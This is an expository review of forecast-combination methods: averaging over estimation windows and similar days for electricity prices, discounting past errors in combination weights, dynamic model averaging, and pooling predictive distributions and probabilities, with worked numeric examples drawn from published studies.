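In *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, Serafin and Nitka (2025) fitted models to the past days most like the one they were forecasting, rather than assuming that the most recent days were the most relevant. Similarly, a forecaster might give data from past recessions extra weight during a recession.

For each forecast, they measured how similar each past day was to the target day in recent prices, fuel prices and forecast demand, then fitted the model to the k most similar days. They found the value of k that would have given the smallest error on each day of a trial period. They then forecast the target day with each of those values and averaged the forecasts.

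Averaging across windows and discount rates was tested on data from Germany, Spain and New England from 2021 to 2024, a period that includes Europe's energy crisis. The table shows root mean squared forecast errors (RMSFEs) for six of the twelve market-years.

| Market and year | One window, 728 days | All 673 windows | Six windows | 182 most similar days | Similar days, averaged over k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
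| Germany 2021 | 28.4 | 25.3 | 23.8 | 23.4 | 23.3 |
| Germany 2024 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 34.8 | 34.7 | 34.0 |
| Spain 2022 | 31.2 | 30.3 | 29.4 | 30.8 | 28.9 |
| Spain 2023 | 19.3 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| New England 2023 | 15.9 | 15.2 | 14.2 | 13.1 | 12.8 |
| New England 2024 | 14.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 13.7 | 13.2 |

The full method beat the single window and both window averages in every market-year except Spain in 2023, when the six-window average was slightly better. Serafin and Nitka report no significance tests, so small differences such as 23.4 versus 23.3 may be due to chance.

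The average of the six windows beat the single two-year window in 11 of the 12 market-years, by up to 18%. The exception was New England in 2024, where it did 3% worse. The short windows probably caused that loss, because the full average, which gives them little weight, beat the two-year window there. The full average usually gained less than the six-window average, but it beat the two-year window in all 12 market-years, by 2% to 11%. It is the safer choice for someone with no evidence on which windows suit their market.

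Serafin and Nitka conclude that averaging contributed most to their method's accuracy. Their results for Spain in 2022 support this: choosing 182 similar days lowered the RMSFE only from 31.2 to 30.8, while averaging over k lowered it to 28.9. But in Germany in 2021, choosing similar days produced nearly all of the improvement. The best k also varied, tending to be 100 or less in volatile periods and between 200 and 300 when prices were lower, which is a good reason not to rely on a single value.

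### Will this work elsewhere?

The six-window set was chosen by comparing many sets on past prices, and Marcjasz and colleagues raised its shortest window after finding that 28 days worked poorly, so their own results overstate how well the set works. Serafin and Nitka's results are better evidence because they used prices from years after the set was published. But Uniejewski and Maciejowska cite earlier work that had to adjust the set for some markets.

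The twelve market-years are also not independent. Germany and Spain went through the same energy crisis, and one research group at Wrocław University of Science and Technology produced nearly all the window-averaging studies described here, using similar models.

Those models are mostly linear regressions with a dozen or so coefficients, and a two-month window may be too short for a large neural network. Fezzi and Mosetti tried two small networks, with 25 and 64 coefficients. Even with windows chosen for the networks, both had a higher average MAE than the best regression in each market.

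The window lengths won't carry over to data of another frequency. Fifty-six days is a short window for a power trader, but 56 months is almost half of the wholesaler's record. She could still try averaging a few short windows with a few long ones if the shortest has several observations per coefficient.

The size of the gain will depend on the series. Share returns are so hard to predict that the choice of past data hardly matters. Electricity prices are much more predictable, but what predicts them keeps changing, so choosing the data well helps more.

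### Accuracy and profit

Serafin and Nitka also used each forecast to trade with a simulated battery. Each day, they chose one hour to charge and another to discharge to maximize the forecast profit after energy losses. They traded only if the forecast profit was at least €50, the assumed cost of one cycle.

The full similar-days method was the most accurate in nearly every market-year, but it never earned the highest total profit of the seven methods compared. In Germany in 2021 it earned €5,125, less than the six-window average's €5,534 and barely more than the single window's €5,028. A trader with perfect foresight would have earned €7,756. Across markets and years, accuracy and profit were only weakly related, and in Germany they seemed unrelated.

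One reason is that the battery's profit depends on the difference between two prices on the same day. If a forecast is €20 too high in every hour, its RMSFE is large, but the battery will usually still charge and discharge in the same two hours. A forecast with smaller errors can lose money if it gets the order of the hours wrong. The RMSFE also depends heavily on the size of a few price spikes, while choosing the right hours only requires predicting when the spikes will come.

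Luck is another reason. In New England in 2023, the average of all windows had an RMSFE 5% lower than the single window's but earned half as much, $148 from only 25 trades against $295 from only 18. Serafin and Nitka say that a realistic cost per cycle is closer to €100 than €50. At that cost, the same trades would have lost money on average in both Spain and New England, whichever of the seven methods the trader used.

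## How should a model's old track record be discounted?

The estimation window and γ determine how each model uses old observations. A forecaster who pools several models must also decide how much their old errors should count when she sets the weights. The simplest method is to discount the errors in inverse-MSFE weights. She multiplies each past squared error by δ^k, where k is the error's age in periods, and adds up the results for each member:

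Sᵢ = Σₖ δ^k e²ᵢ,ₜ₋ₖ

Member i's weight is then (1/Sᵢ)/Σⱼ(1/Sⱼ). With δ = 1, the weights are ordinary inverse-MSFE weights, and as δ approaches 0, they depend only on each member's latest error.

### Speed and noise

Suppose we combine forecasts from two models, A and B, whose errors average zero and are uncorrelated. For 60 months, A's errors have a variance of 1 and B's have a variance of 3, and then the variances swap. The best weight on the more accurate model is 0.75 both before and after the swap.

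The table shows B's weight at various times after the swap, assuming squared errors equal their expected values. The last column shows how much chance moves the weights. It gives the range that would contain A's weight just before the swap about two thirds of the time, if errors are normally distributed.

| δ | B after 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months | A's usual range before the swap |
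|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.86 |

Without discounting, B needs five years to reach half the weight. With δ = 0.95 it needs just over 13 months, and with δ = 0.8 just over three months. Each of these two times is roughly the half-life of an error at that δ.

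Faster switching makes the weights noisier. Just before the swap, noise in the weights raises the pool's MSFE above its minimum of 0.75 by about 1% with δ = 1, 2% with δ = 0.95 and 9% with δ = 0.8. In the five years after the swap, the average MSFEs are about 1.26, 0.94 and 0.87, respectively. Equal weights, which ignore the track record, would give 1.00 throughout, so they beat undiscounted weights over those five years.

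This example favours fast discounting because one member is three times as accurate as the other. If the variances were 1 and 1.5 and never changed, equal weights would give an MSFE of 0.625. Discounted weights would give about 0.61 with δ = 0.95 and 0.66 with δ = 0.8. A low δ adds noise, so it helps only when the members differ a lot in accuracy and the more accurate one changes fairly often.

### Where the method came from

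*Time-varying Forecast Combination for High-Dimensional Data* (Chen and Maung, 2020) traces combination weights that change over time back to Bates and Granger, whose 1969 paper proposed discounting past errors exponentially or using only recent ones. Diebold and Pauly extended the idea to regression weights in 1987. They regress past outcomes on past forecasts, as Granger and Ramanathan did, but give recent squared residuals more weight.

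Stock and Watson included discounted inverse-MSFE weights in the 2004 study where they named the forecast combination puzzle. But according to Qian and colleagues, the methods that adapted least to the data were among the best in that study.

Other researchers have modelled how the weights change, for example by letting them switch between a few states. Chen and Maung assume only that the weights change smoothly, and estimate them with a regression that favours recent data. The best window for that regression is proportional to T^(4/5), where T is the number of past forecasts, so 32 times as many forecasts would need a window 16 times as long. In their simulations, their method beat existing schemes when there were structural changes.

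### Exponential weights and regret

Online learning, a branch of computer science, studies forecasts and decisions made in sequence. Its researchers usually judge a pool by its regret, which *Model Compression for Dynamic Forecast Combination* (Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues, 2021) describes as the average error relative to the best the forecaster could have obtained. The benchmark is usually the best single member in hindsight. Many results concern total regret, which is the average multiplied by the number of periods.

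The standard method weights member i in proportion to exp(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is its total squared error so far and η, the learning rate, sets how strongly the weights react to that error. The method has a guarantee that can be proved in a few lines.

Suppose no member ever misses by more than B, and set η = 1/(2B²). In that range exp(−η × error²) is a concave function of the forecast, so its value at the pooled forecast F is at least the weighted average of its values at the members' forecasts:

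exp(−η(y − F)²) ≥ Σwᵢ exp(−η(y − fᵢ)²)

The right-hand side is also the factor by which the sum of all the exp(−ηLᵢ) shrinks in that period. Multiplying these inequalities over all periods gives

exp(−ηL_pool) ≥ (1/N)Σ exp(−ηLᵢ) ≥ (1/N)exp(−ηL_best)

and taking logarithms gives

L_pool ≤ L_best + 2B² ln N

The proof assumes nothing about where the outcomes come from, so they could contain any number of breaks, or an opponent could choose them to make the pool do badly. The total extra loss doesn't grow with time, so the loss per period shrinks in proportion to ln(N)/T. Qian and colleagues give the same rate for the extra loss from trying to match the best member.

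However, the guarantee is weak for short records. Suppose the wholesaler's eight forecasts never miss by more than 20. The permitted extra loss is then 2 × 400 × ln 8, or 1,664, which is about 14 a month over ten years. If orders vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5, even a perfect model has an MSFE of 25, and her pool's MSFE could be more than 50% higher without violating the guarantee. She also has to know the largest possible miss in advance.

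The guarantee also does not limit how much worse the pool can do than other pools. When A and B have error variances of 1 and 3, exponential weighting eventually puts nearly all the weight on A, giving an MSFE of 1, whereas weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would give 0.75. Qian and colleagues propose adding the equal average as an extra member, which extends the guarantee to that average. With eight forecasts, this raises the permitted extra loss by only 6%, because ln N rises from ln 8 to ln 9.

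### When the best member changes

The guarantee covers total loss over the whole record, so the pool can do badly for years after a change without violating it. In the example of A and B, with η = 1/2 and squared errors equal to their expected values, A has a total loss of 60 after 60 months and B has 180, so B's weight is about 10⁻²⁶. B doesn't reach half the weight until its total loss equals A's, which takes another 60 months.

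The fixed-share rule prevents this. After each update the forecaster takes a small share s of every member's weight and divides it equally among all N members. If vᵢ is the weight after the exponential update, the new weight is

wᵢ = (1 − s)vᵢ + s/N

With s = 0.01 and two members, no weight can fall below 0.005, so B's weight passes one half just five months after the swap.

The rule also has a guarantee, and its benchmark is more demanding: the best sequence of members with m changes of leader. The permitted extra loss over T periods is

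2B²[(m + 1) ln N + m ln(1/s) + (T − m − 1) ln(1/(1 − s))]

For eight members, 120 months, one change and s = 0.01, this is almost five times the limit on extra loss for plain exponential weights against a single best member. The wholesaler's record is far too short for such a guarantee to reassure her. The example's learning rate of 1/2 is also too high for the guarantee, which would hold at that rate only if no error ever exceeded 1. The rule may still work well in practice, but that has to be tested on data.

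### Dynamic model averaging

Discounting also limits how far a member can fall behind. *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging* (Raftery, Kárný and Ettler, 2010) applies discounting to the probabilities that a Bayesian forecaster gives to competing models. The paper used the method on a cold rolling mill, but economists soon adopted it.

Each model produces a probability density for the next outcome. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's probability by the density that model gave the outcome and rescaling the results to sum to one. Before the next forecast, she raises every probability to the power δ and rescales again. If two models have probabilities of 90% and 10%, δ = 0.95 changes them to 89% and 11%, and δ = 0.8 changes them to 85% and 15%.

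Let π be a model's probability before an outcome and p the density it gave to that outcome. Apart from a constant that is the same for every model,

log π_new = δ(log π + log p)

Applying this repeatedly shows that a model's log probability is δ times its latest log score, log p, plus δ² times the one before, and so on. Raising probabilities to a power below one is therefore the same as discounting past log scores. With δ = 1, the method is standard Bayesian model averaging.

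A lower δ shortens the memory and, because it shrinks even the latest score, pulls the weights towards equality. But the weights can still be extreme. If A and B both forecast normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the better model's long-run weight is about 98% with δ = 0.8 and almost 100% with δ = 0.95. When models differ this much, dynamic model averaging mostly selects whichever has done best recently.

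### Forecasting US inflation

Koop and Korobilis (2011), in *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging*, tested the method on quarterly US inflation from 1970 to 2008, using the data available at the time of each forecast. Each model included the last two values of inflation and a different subset of 14 predictors, for 16,384 models in total. They also discounted old observations within each model, using a separate factor that corresponds to γ.

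Which models received the most weight changed considerably over time. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the Treasury bill rate was a good predictor in the 1970s, but the pool abruptly dropped it around 1980. A survey of expected inflation predicted poorly early on but became the dominant predictor after the mid-1980s.

The table shows MSFEs with γ = 0.99. "Average" uses all the models, and "select" uses only the most probable model each quarter. The two inflation measures are the price indices for GDP and for personal consumption.

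| Measure and horizon | Average, δ = 0.99 | Average, δ = 0.95 | Select, δ = 0.99 | Select, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 1 quarter | 14.60 | 14.37 | 15.78 | 12.81 |
| GDP, 4 quarters | 18.60 | 17.89 | 19.97 | 16.40 |
| GDP, 8 quarters | 25.42 | 23.49 | 26.65 | 21.65 |
| Consumption, 1 quarter | 16.14 | 15.81 | 16.62 | 12.89 |
| Consumption, 4 quarters | 25.22 | 23.20 | 28.38 | 21.25 |
| Consumption, 8 quarters | 29.84 | 26.25 | 32.75 | 25.11 |

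Faster discounting lowered the MSFE in every row, by 2% to 12% for averaging and by 18% to 25% for selection. Averaging was always better than selection with δ = 0.99 and always worse with δ = 0.95, probably because a low δ flattens the probabilities, which gives thousands of mediocre models a lot of weight together. Flattening doesn't harm selection because it doesn't change which model ranks first.

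This is an unusual case of a single forecast beating a pool, and a forecaster in 1970 would not have known that δ = 0.95 would do better than 0.99. Koop and Korobilis treated 0.95 to 0.99 as the sensible range and did not estimate δ, because estimating it for so many models would have taken too much computation.

They also compared averaging with the forecasts of the Federal Reserve's staff, measuring the absolute errors of each against those of a no-change forecast. One quarter ahead, the staff's errors were 9% smaller than the no-change forecast's, while the errors from averaging were 20% smaller with both discount factors at 0.99 and 23% smaller with both at 0.95. One year ahead, the staff's errors were 16% smaller, and averaging matched that only with both factors at 0.95.

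### Pooling over discount factors

A forecaster who doesn't know the right δ can pool over several values. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series*, do this in layers. The first layer contains one pool for each of 12 values of δ, from 0.001 to 1. The second layer combines those pools, weighting each by its own discounted score. The forecaster still has to choose a discount factor for the last layer, but this matters less than the choice of a single δ, and it stops mattering as she adds layers and the results converge. The scores can come from any measure of loss, such as one based on trading profits.

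In the simulation, 20 forecasters each assumed a different fixed level for a series, while the true level kept jumping between −1, 0 and 1. The table shows average log scores, where higher is better. A difference of 0.08 means the typical forecast density at the outcome was about 8% higher.

| Method | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging (δ = 1) | −4.34 |
| Equal average of the best three or four over the last five periods | −0.52 |
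| Dynamic model averaging, δ = 0.5 | −0.50 |
| Two layers | −0.42 |
| Many layers | −0.41 |

The single-layer and two-layer methods used values of δ chosen from the first 250 periods only, whereas the equal average was tuned with hindsight. Undiscounted averaging failed because it soon settled on one forecaster, and that forecaster was wrong after most jumps. The two-layer method did well because it could change how much weight it gave to past performance. The average δ in its first layer was close to 1 in calm stretches and dropped towards 0 around a jump.

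The results were similar for monthly exchange rates between the dollar and nine other currencies. With 32 models, the two-layer method scored 22.15 and an equal average of the four best recent models scored 22.10. With 2,048 models, the many-layer pool scored 22.35. The best single model in hindsight scored 21.78, hardly better than the 21.77 of a random walk, which assumes that exchange rate changes are unpredictable. Pooling over δ therefore has more direct support than pooling over γ, although both examples involve many members and frequent changes, which favor pooling over δ.

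It did less well on US inflation with only four models. An equal average of the best two or three models scored −0.01 and the best single model −0.02, and both dynamic model averaging and the two-layer method performed poorly. Bernaciak and Griffin attribute this to weights that moved too far towards one model just before it did badly. At times, all four models' forecasts were also too high, or all too low. No pool with non-negative weights that sum to one can forecast outside its members' range, however quickly the weights adjust. The best method, which scored 0.06, could go outside that range, and on six dates its forecast was higher than all four models'. Adding back part of the pool's last error, as Liu and Vasnev do, would also allow forecasts outside the range.

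### Human forecasts that go stale

Leaving out forecasts that people haven't updated reduces bias but makes the average noisier. Suppose 20 people estimate the probability of an event, and their individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then news arrives that should move the probability by d points, and only ten people update. Averaging those ten gives a mean squared error of 100/10, or 10. Averaging all 20 gives 100/20 plus a squared bias of (d/2)². If d is 2, averaging all 20 is better, with an error of 6. If d is 10, the error is 30, three times that of the updated forecasts alone. The two averages have equal error when d is about 4.5.

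The trade-off is the same as for observations before and after a break, so the same weights apply. If news arrives gradually and people enter forecasts at a steady rate, weights should fall roughly exponentially with age. If one event changes the whole situation, forecasts entered before it should all lose most of their weight at once. Hassoun and colleagues estimate shift dates for this reason.

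The Good Judgment Project kept only about the newest fifth of its ordinary teams' forecasts, which suggests that old forecasts can do a lot of harm. Dropping the rest makes the independent part of the average's error variance about five times as large, so keeping them must have done even more harm. The project kept a larger share of its proven forecasters' forecasts, probably because those forecasters updated more often.

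A platform needs less discounting if it can get its users to update their forecasts. It also has to be careful with questions that few people visit, because the newest fifth of the entries may come from only two or three people.

### Do changing weights beat fixed ones?

Qian and colleagues simulated a series of 150 observations with two breaks. Each value depended on the previous four at first, on the previous two after the first break, and on only the previous one after the second. The pools combined six models that used between one and six past values. The table shows each pool's average squared error relative to equal weighting, with weights based on either all past errors or only the most recent ones. AFTER is a form of exponential weighting designed to match the best model in the pool.

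| Weights | All past errors | Last 40 | Last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1.026 | 1.060 | 1.64 |
| Bates–Granger, ignoring correlations | 1.005 | 0.992 | 0.980 |
| AFTER | 1.047 | 0.991 | 0.952 |

When the weights were based on all past errors, every scheme did worse than equal weights. Shortening the record made regression much worse, since it had to estimate six weights from as few as 20 observations. (The figure of 1.64 is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.42.) But it helped the other two schemes, which then beat equal weights by 2% and 5%. Discarding old errors can therefore help simpler weighting schemes but hurt those that depend on estimated correlations.

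The simulation is extreme. Qian and colleagues drew each coefficient at random between 0 and 1, but a series with positive coefficients is stable only if they sum to less than one. With four coefficients, that happens in one draw in 24. Unless the researchers screened out the unstable draws, most of their series grew explosively until at least the first break.

Tests on real data are less favourable to changing weights. Cerqueira and Torgo (2023), in *Multi-output Ensembles for Multi-step Forecasting*, pooled 30 models on each of 3,568 series, including electricity use, traffic and taxi rides, and forecast up to 18 steps ahead. Of the eight alternatives they tried, only two systematically beat equal weights. One weighted the models by their errors over the last 50 observations. The other trained a second set of models to predict the size of each original model's next error. The second method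 beat equal weights by more than 1% on about 40% of the series, lost by more than 1% on about 25%, and was within 1% on the rest.

Exponential weights and fixed share ranked near the bottom, along with the methods that picked a single model. This fits the guarantees for the first two, which only cover matching the best individual model. An equal average of 30 reasonable models is often better than any of them.

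Changing weights also did worse at longer horizons. Five of the eight alternatives beat equal weights one step ahead, but only two did 18 steps ahead. A likely cause is that a forecaster learns the error of an 18-step forecast only 18 periods after making it, so even her newest evidence about the members is old. If A and B made forecasts twelve months ahead, their swap would not begin to affect the weights for a year, whatever the value of δ.

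A forecaster can also let weights depend on the state of the economy. Lee and Seregina (2023), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, applied this approach to the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, who tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic together. They separated these shared errors from individual ones, then estimated different weights for each regime, using data from both before and after each break. Their combined forecasts beat equally weighted ones. However, the method only handles breaks that have already happened, so it doesn't protect a forecaster from the next one.

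In *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses*, van Eijk and Ghosh (2025) discounted analysts' past performance when combining their forecasts of company revenue. Share prices react strongly to whether revenue beats the analysts' average forecast, so they chose weights that made the combined forecast better at predicting whether it would, or more often closer to actual revenue than the average was. In one version they estimated the discount factor along with the weights, and they report better results than with equal weights. But a company publishes its revenue only four times a year, so ten years of results provide at most 40 errors per analyst. With a quarterly δ of 0.8, those 40 carry about as much information as nine equally weighted errors.

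## Does averaging also work for probabilities and whole distributions?

Most of the pools so far have produced a single number. A wholesaler whose best guess is 105 orders also needs to know how likely orders are to exceed, say, 115 when she decides how much stock to hold. A predictive distribution gives a probability for every range of outcomes. The Bank of England's fan charts are a well-known example. Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues (2018), in *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics*, explain that growth should fall within the chart's darkest band 30 times out of 100.

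Averaging distributions usually improves forecasts, for much the same reasons that averaging numbers does. But there are several ways to average distributions, and the most common one makes good forecasts too vague.

### How to score a distribution

Forecasts are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, because if the wholesaler gave the long-run distribution of orders every month, her forecasts would be calibrated but would ignore everything she knew about next month. A good forecast is also sharp, which means it puts most of its probability on a narrow range. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) describes the goal as maximum sharpness subject to calibration.

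Scoring rules reward both qualities at once. One is the log score, already used in dynamic model averaging, which is higher when the forecast gave the actual outcome a higher density. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative probabilities with a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than x, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is its absolute error.

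The log score penalizes surprises much more heavily than the CRPS does, so one large miss can decide a comparison of log scores. For a normal forecast with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an outcome of 5 instead of 0 raises the CRPS from 0.23 to 4.44 and lowers the log score from −0.92 to −13.42.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

Suppose two forecasts are normal distributions with a variance of 1 and means of −1 and +1. The linear pool averages their probabilities at every x, as if a coin toss decided which forecast to believe. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 2. Half of that variance comes from the variance within each forecast, and half from the disagreement between their means. According to Aastveit and colleagues, the US Survey of Professional Forecasters has in effect combined its members' distributions this way, with equal weights, since 1968.

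Quantile averaging averages the members' values at each percentile. Here the 95th percentiles are 0.64 and 2.64, which average to 1.64. Averaging every percentile this way gives a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows that quantile averaging preserves the members' shape whenever they are shifted or stretched versions of one distribution. The linear pool doesn't preserve that shape, and in this example it would have two peaks if the means were any further apart.

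The wholesaler's two forecasts could be centred on 100 and 110 units, each with a standard deviation of 5. To have enough stock 95% of the time, she would hold about 113 units if she averaged the quantiles and about 116 if she averaged the probabilities.

Which is right depends on why the members disagree. The table gives expected log scores for the forecasts with means of −1 and +1.

| What produces the outcome | Linear pool | Quantile average |
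|---|---|---|
| A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 | −1.54 | −1.42 |
| One of the two members' distributions, with equal chances | −1.76 | −1.92 |

In the first row, both members have the right spread, but estimation error has shifted one too low and the other too high. Quantile averaging cancels those errors. In the second row, one member is right, but nobody knows which. The wholesaler would face this situation if her largest customer were about to either renew or leave, and she should keep both possibilities in her forecast.

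Whether a forecaster averages probabilities or quantiles, the combined forecast's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can't be worse than the average CRPS of the individual forecasts. For the log score, only averaging probabilities (the linear pool) guarantees this, of the two methods.

In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler showed that the two methods give distributions with the same mean, but that averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) cites their work and a later comparison as evidence that quantile averaging tends to do better. A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that differ mainly in their random starting points, so its members disagree largely by chance, as in the first row.

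Human experts are often overconfident. The equally weighted linear pool offsets some of this because it produces a wider distribution than quantile averaging, which leaves the overconfidence in place. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) examined 49 studies of expert judgement. A test at the 5% level rejected the calibration of the quantile average in 28 of them, but that of the linear pool in only 2.

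Median aggregation and trimming are compromises between the two. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes taking the median of the experts' cumulative probabilities at each x, which gives better calibration than the linear pool when the experts are independent and well calibrated. A forecaster can also trim the pool, dropping the outermost distributions to narrow it or the innermost ones to widen it.

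### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

A forecaster can check calibration by recording where each outcome fell in its predictive distribution, as a fraction between 0 and 1. An outcome at the 30th percentile gives 0.3. If the forecasts are calibrated, every fraction is equally likely, and the variance of the fractions is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The linear pool's fraction is the weighted average of its members' fractions. Unless the members always agree, that average varies less than the members' fractions do, so its variance is below 1/12. Too many outcomes then fall near the middle of the pooled distribution and too few in its tails, so the pool is too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan prove this for any number of calibrated members that sometimes differ and any positive weights that sum to one, so better weights can't solve the problem. They add that real members are often too narrow,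 which helps explain why linear pools do well in practice.

Gneiting and Ranjan illustrated the result by simulating an outcome as the sum of one public variable, three private variables and noise. Each of three forecasters knew the public variable and one private variable, and gave the correct distribution for someone with that knowledge. Gneiting and Ranjan fitted the pools to 500 outcomes and tested them on another 500.

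| Forecast | Variance of fractions | Typical standard deviation | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best member | 0.085 | 1.73 | −1.992 |
| Linear pool | 0.066 | 1.94 | −1.922 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 0.081 | 1.62 | −1.892 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.084 | 1.57 | −1.886 |

The linear pool's distribution was wider than any member's, but it still forecast better than all of them. Correcting its width increased the improvement by about half.

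The spread-adjusted pool multiplies each member's spread around its median by a factor c before averaging. Here the best c was 0.78, and earlier estimates for weather forecasts ranged from 0.65 to 1.03. The beta-transformed pool passes the linear pool's cumulative probabilities through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. If both of the beta distribution's parameters are 1, nothing changes. If both are 1.5, close to the estimates in this simulation, 10% becomes 5% and 90% becomes 95%, which takes probability out of the tails. Unlike the spread-adjusted pool, this pool can also correct the spread when every member's forecast is far too high.

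Both remedies require past forecasts to estimate the extra parameters. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) estimates them for weather forecasts by minimising the CRPS. The beta-transformed pool remains less common than the plain linear pool, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025).

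Averaging quantiles with equal weights would have an expected log score of about −1.88 in this simulation, roughly as good as the remedies, without requiring any estimation. But the combined forecast would also be too wide, with a standard deviation of 1.77 when its errors have a standard deviation of 1.56. A forecaster who knew all four variables would score −1.42, so pooling the information would again be much better than pooling the forecasts.

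### Pushing probabilities away from 50%

For yes-or-no events, the same problem makes the average probability too cautious. Suppose an event happens if the sum of three independent standard normal numbers is positive. Ann sees the first number, Bob sees the second and nobody sees the third. If Ann and Bob both see 0.74, each correctly gives the event a 70% chance, so their average is also 70%. But someone who saw both numbers would give it a 93% chance, because the third number only has to exceed −1.48. Ann and Bob each allow for not knowing the other's number, and averaging keeps that allowance even though together they know both.

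Many forecasters therefore push the average away from 50%, which they call extremizing. One way is to raise the odds to a power a:

p/(1 − p) becomes (p/(1 − p))^a

With a = 1.5, 70% becomes 78%, and with a = 2 it becomes 84%. In this example, a has to be about 3 to reach the correct 93%. The less the forecasters' information overlaps, the larger a should be.

Extremizing makes the combined forecast worse when the forecasters share the same information. If Ann and Bob had both seen the first number, 70% would be correct. A 70% forecast would then have an expected log score of −0.61, while a 93% forecast would have −0.85, worse than the −0.69 from always saying 50%. Extremizing can also do harm when forecasters are overconfident, because their probabilities are already too extreme.

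Extremizing can also move the average in the wrong direction when the event is rare. Suppose an event normally has a 5% chance, and two people with separate evidence both say 20%. If their evidence is independent given the outcome, each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 4.75, and together they imply a 54% chance. Extremizing with a = 2 would lower the 20% average to 6%, because it moves the average away from 50% when it should move away from the normal rate of 5%.

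The logarithmic pool is another alternative to averaging probabilities. For yes-or-no events, it averages the logarithms of the odds, which gives more influence to a forecaster who is nearly certain. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites evidence that the logarithmic pool typically beats averaging probabilities on real data. It doesn't replace extremizing, though, because two forecasts of 70% still combine to 70%.

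The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against the logarithmic pool with an example in which one expert says 1% and another says 10%. Averaging log odds gives 3.2%, and averaging probabilities gives 5.5%. The post recommends 5.5% if you have no idea which expert to trust. That is correct if exactly one of them has the right probability, just as the linear pool was right when one of the two distributions was. If each expert knows something the other doesn't, both averages may be far from the right probability.

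### Weights from past log scores

Stephen Hall and James Mitchell proposed in 2007 that forecasters choose the linear pool's weights to maximise its average log score on past outcomes. John Geweke and Gianni Amisano later studied the properties of such pools. If pᵢ(yₜ) is the density that member i gave to outcome t, the weights maximise

(1/T) Σₜ log(Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(yₜ))

Bayesian model averaging is dynamic model averaging without the discounting. It also produces a linear pool, but it weights each model by the estimated probability that the model is the true one. If one of the models is true, it should end up with all the weight. If they are all wrong, the model with the best average log score usually still ends up with nearly all the weight, even when a mixture would forecast much better.

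Suppose each month's outcome has a 55% chance of coming from the +1 forecast's distribution and a 45% chance of coming from the −1 forecast's. The best weights are then 0.55 and 0.45, which give an expected log score of about −1.75, compared with −2.32 for the better forecast alone. After 100 months, Bayesian model averaging has put more than 99% of the weight on one forecast in about 90% of cases. The worse forecast has the larger weight in roughly a quarter of all cases.

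Choosing weights by the pool's own log score avoids the problem, but the weights are still estimates. In Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation, the linear pool's three weights, estimated from 500 past outcomes, were 0.21, 0.25 and 0.53, each with a standard error of about 0.08. With 60 outcomes, the standard errors would be about 0.24. So when the record is short and the members are similar, equal weights are as hard to beat for distributions as for single numbers.

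### Averaging distributions over windows

Serafin, Uniejewski and Weron extended window averaging to distributions in *Averaging Predictive Distributions Across Calibration Windows for Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2019). They started with point forecasts from six windows, 56 to 728 days long, that had worked well before. They then used quantile regression, which estimates each percentile of the price as a linear function of the point forecasts. They fitted this regression on a separate window of past forecasts, trying all 351 lengths from 14 to 364 days. The test covered 582 days on Nord Pool and 728 on PJM.

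They first compared two ways of using the six point forecasts. One put all six into the regression, which meant estimating seven coefficients for every percentile. The other averaged them first, which left only two coefficients to estimate. Averaging first gave better distributions in both markets at every window length.

Next they averaged the resulting distributions over windows. Averaging over every seventh length, 51 windows in all, beat even the single window that proved best in hindsight. Two sets of six windows did better still, and significantly better than all the other sets. One used windows of 14, 21, 28, 308, 336 and 364 days, and the other replaced 21 and 28 with 42 and 70. As with point forecasts, a few short and a few long windows worked best. But the researchers compared the sets on the test data, so a trader who copied the best set should expect a smaller advantage.

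They averaged the distributions using linear pools. They rejected quantile averaging because its greater sharpness had helped elsewhere but not with electricity prices.

Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski (2023), in *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach*, condensed the point forecasts from all 673 window lengths from 56 to 728 days into at most a few components. They also let the spread of the forecasts across windows affect the width of the prediction intervals. On German and Polish prices, this gave more accurate distributions than quantile regression on the six forecasts or on their average.

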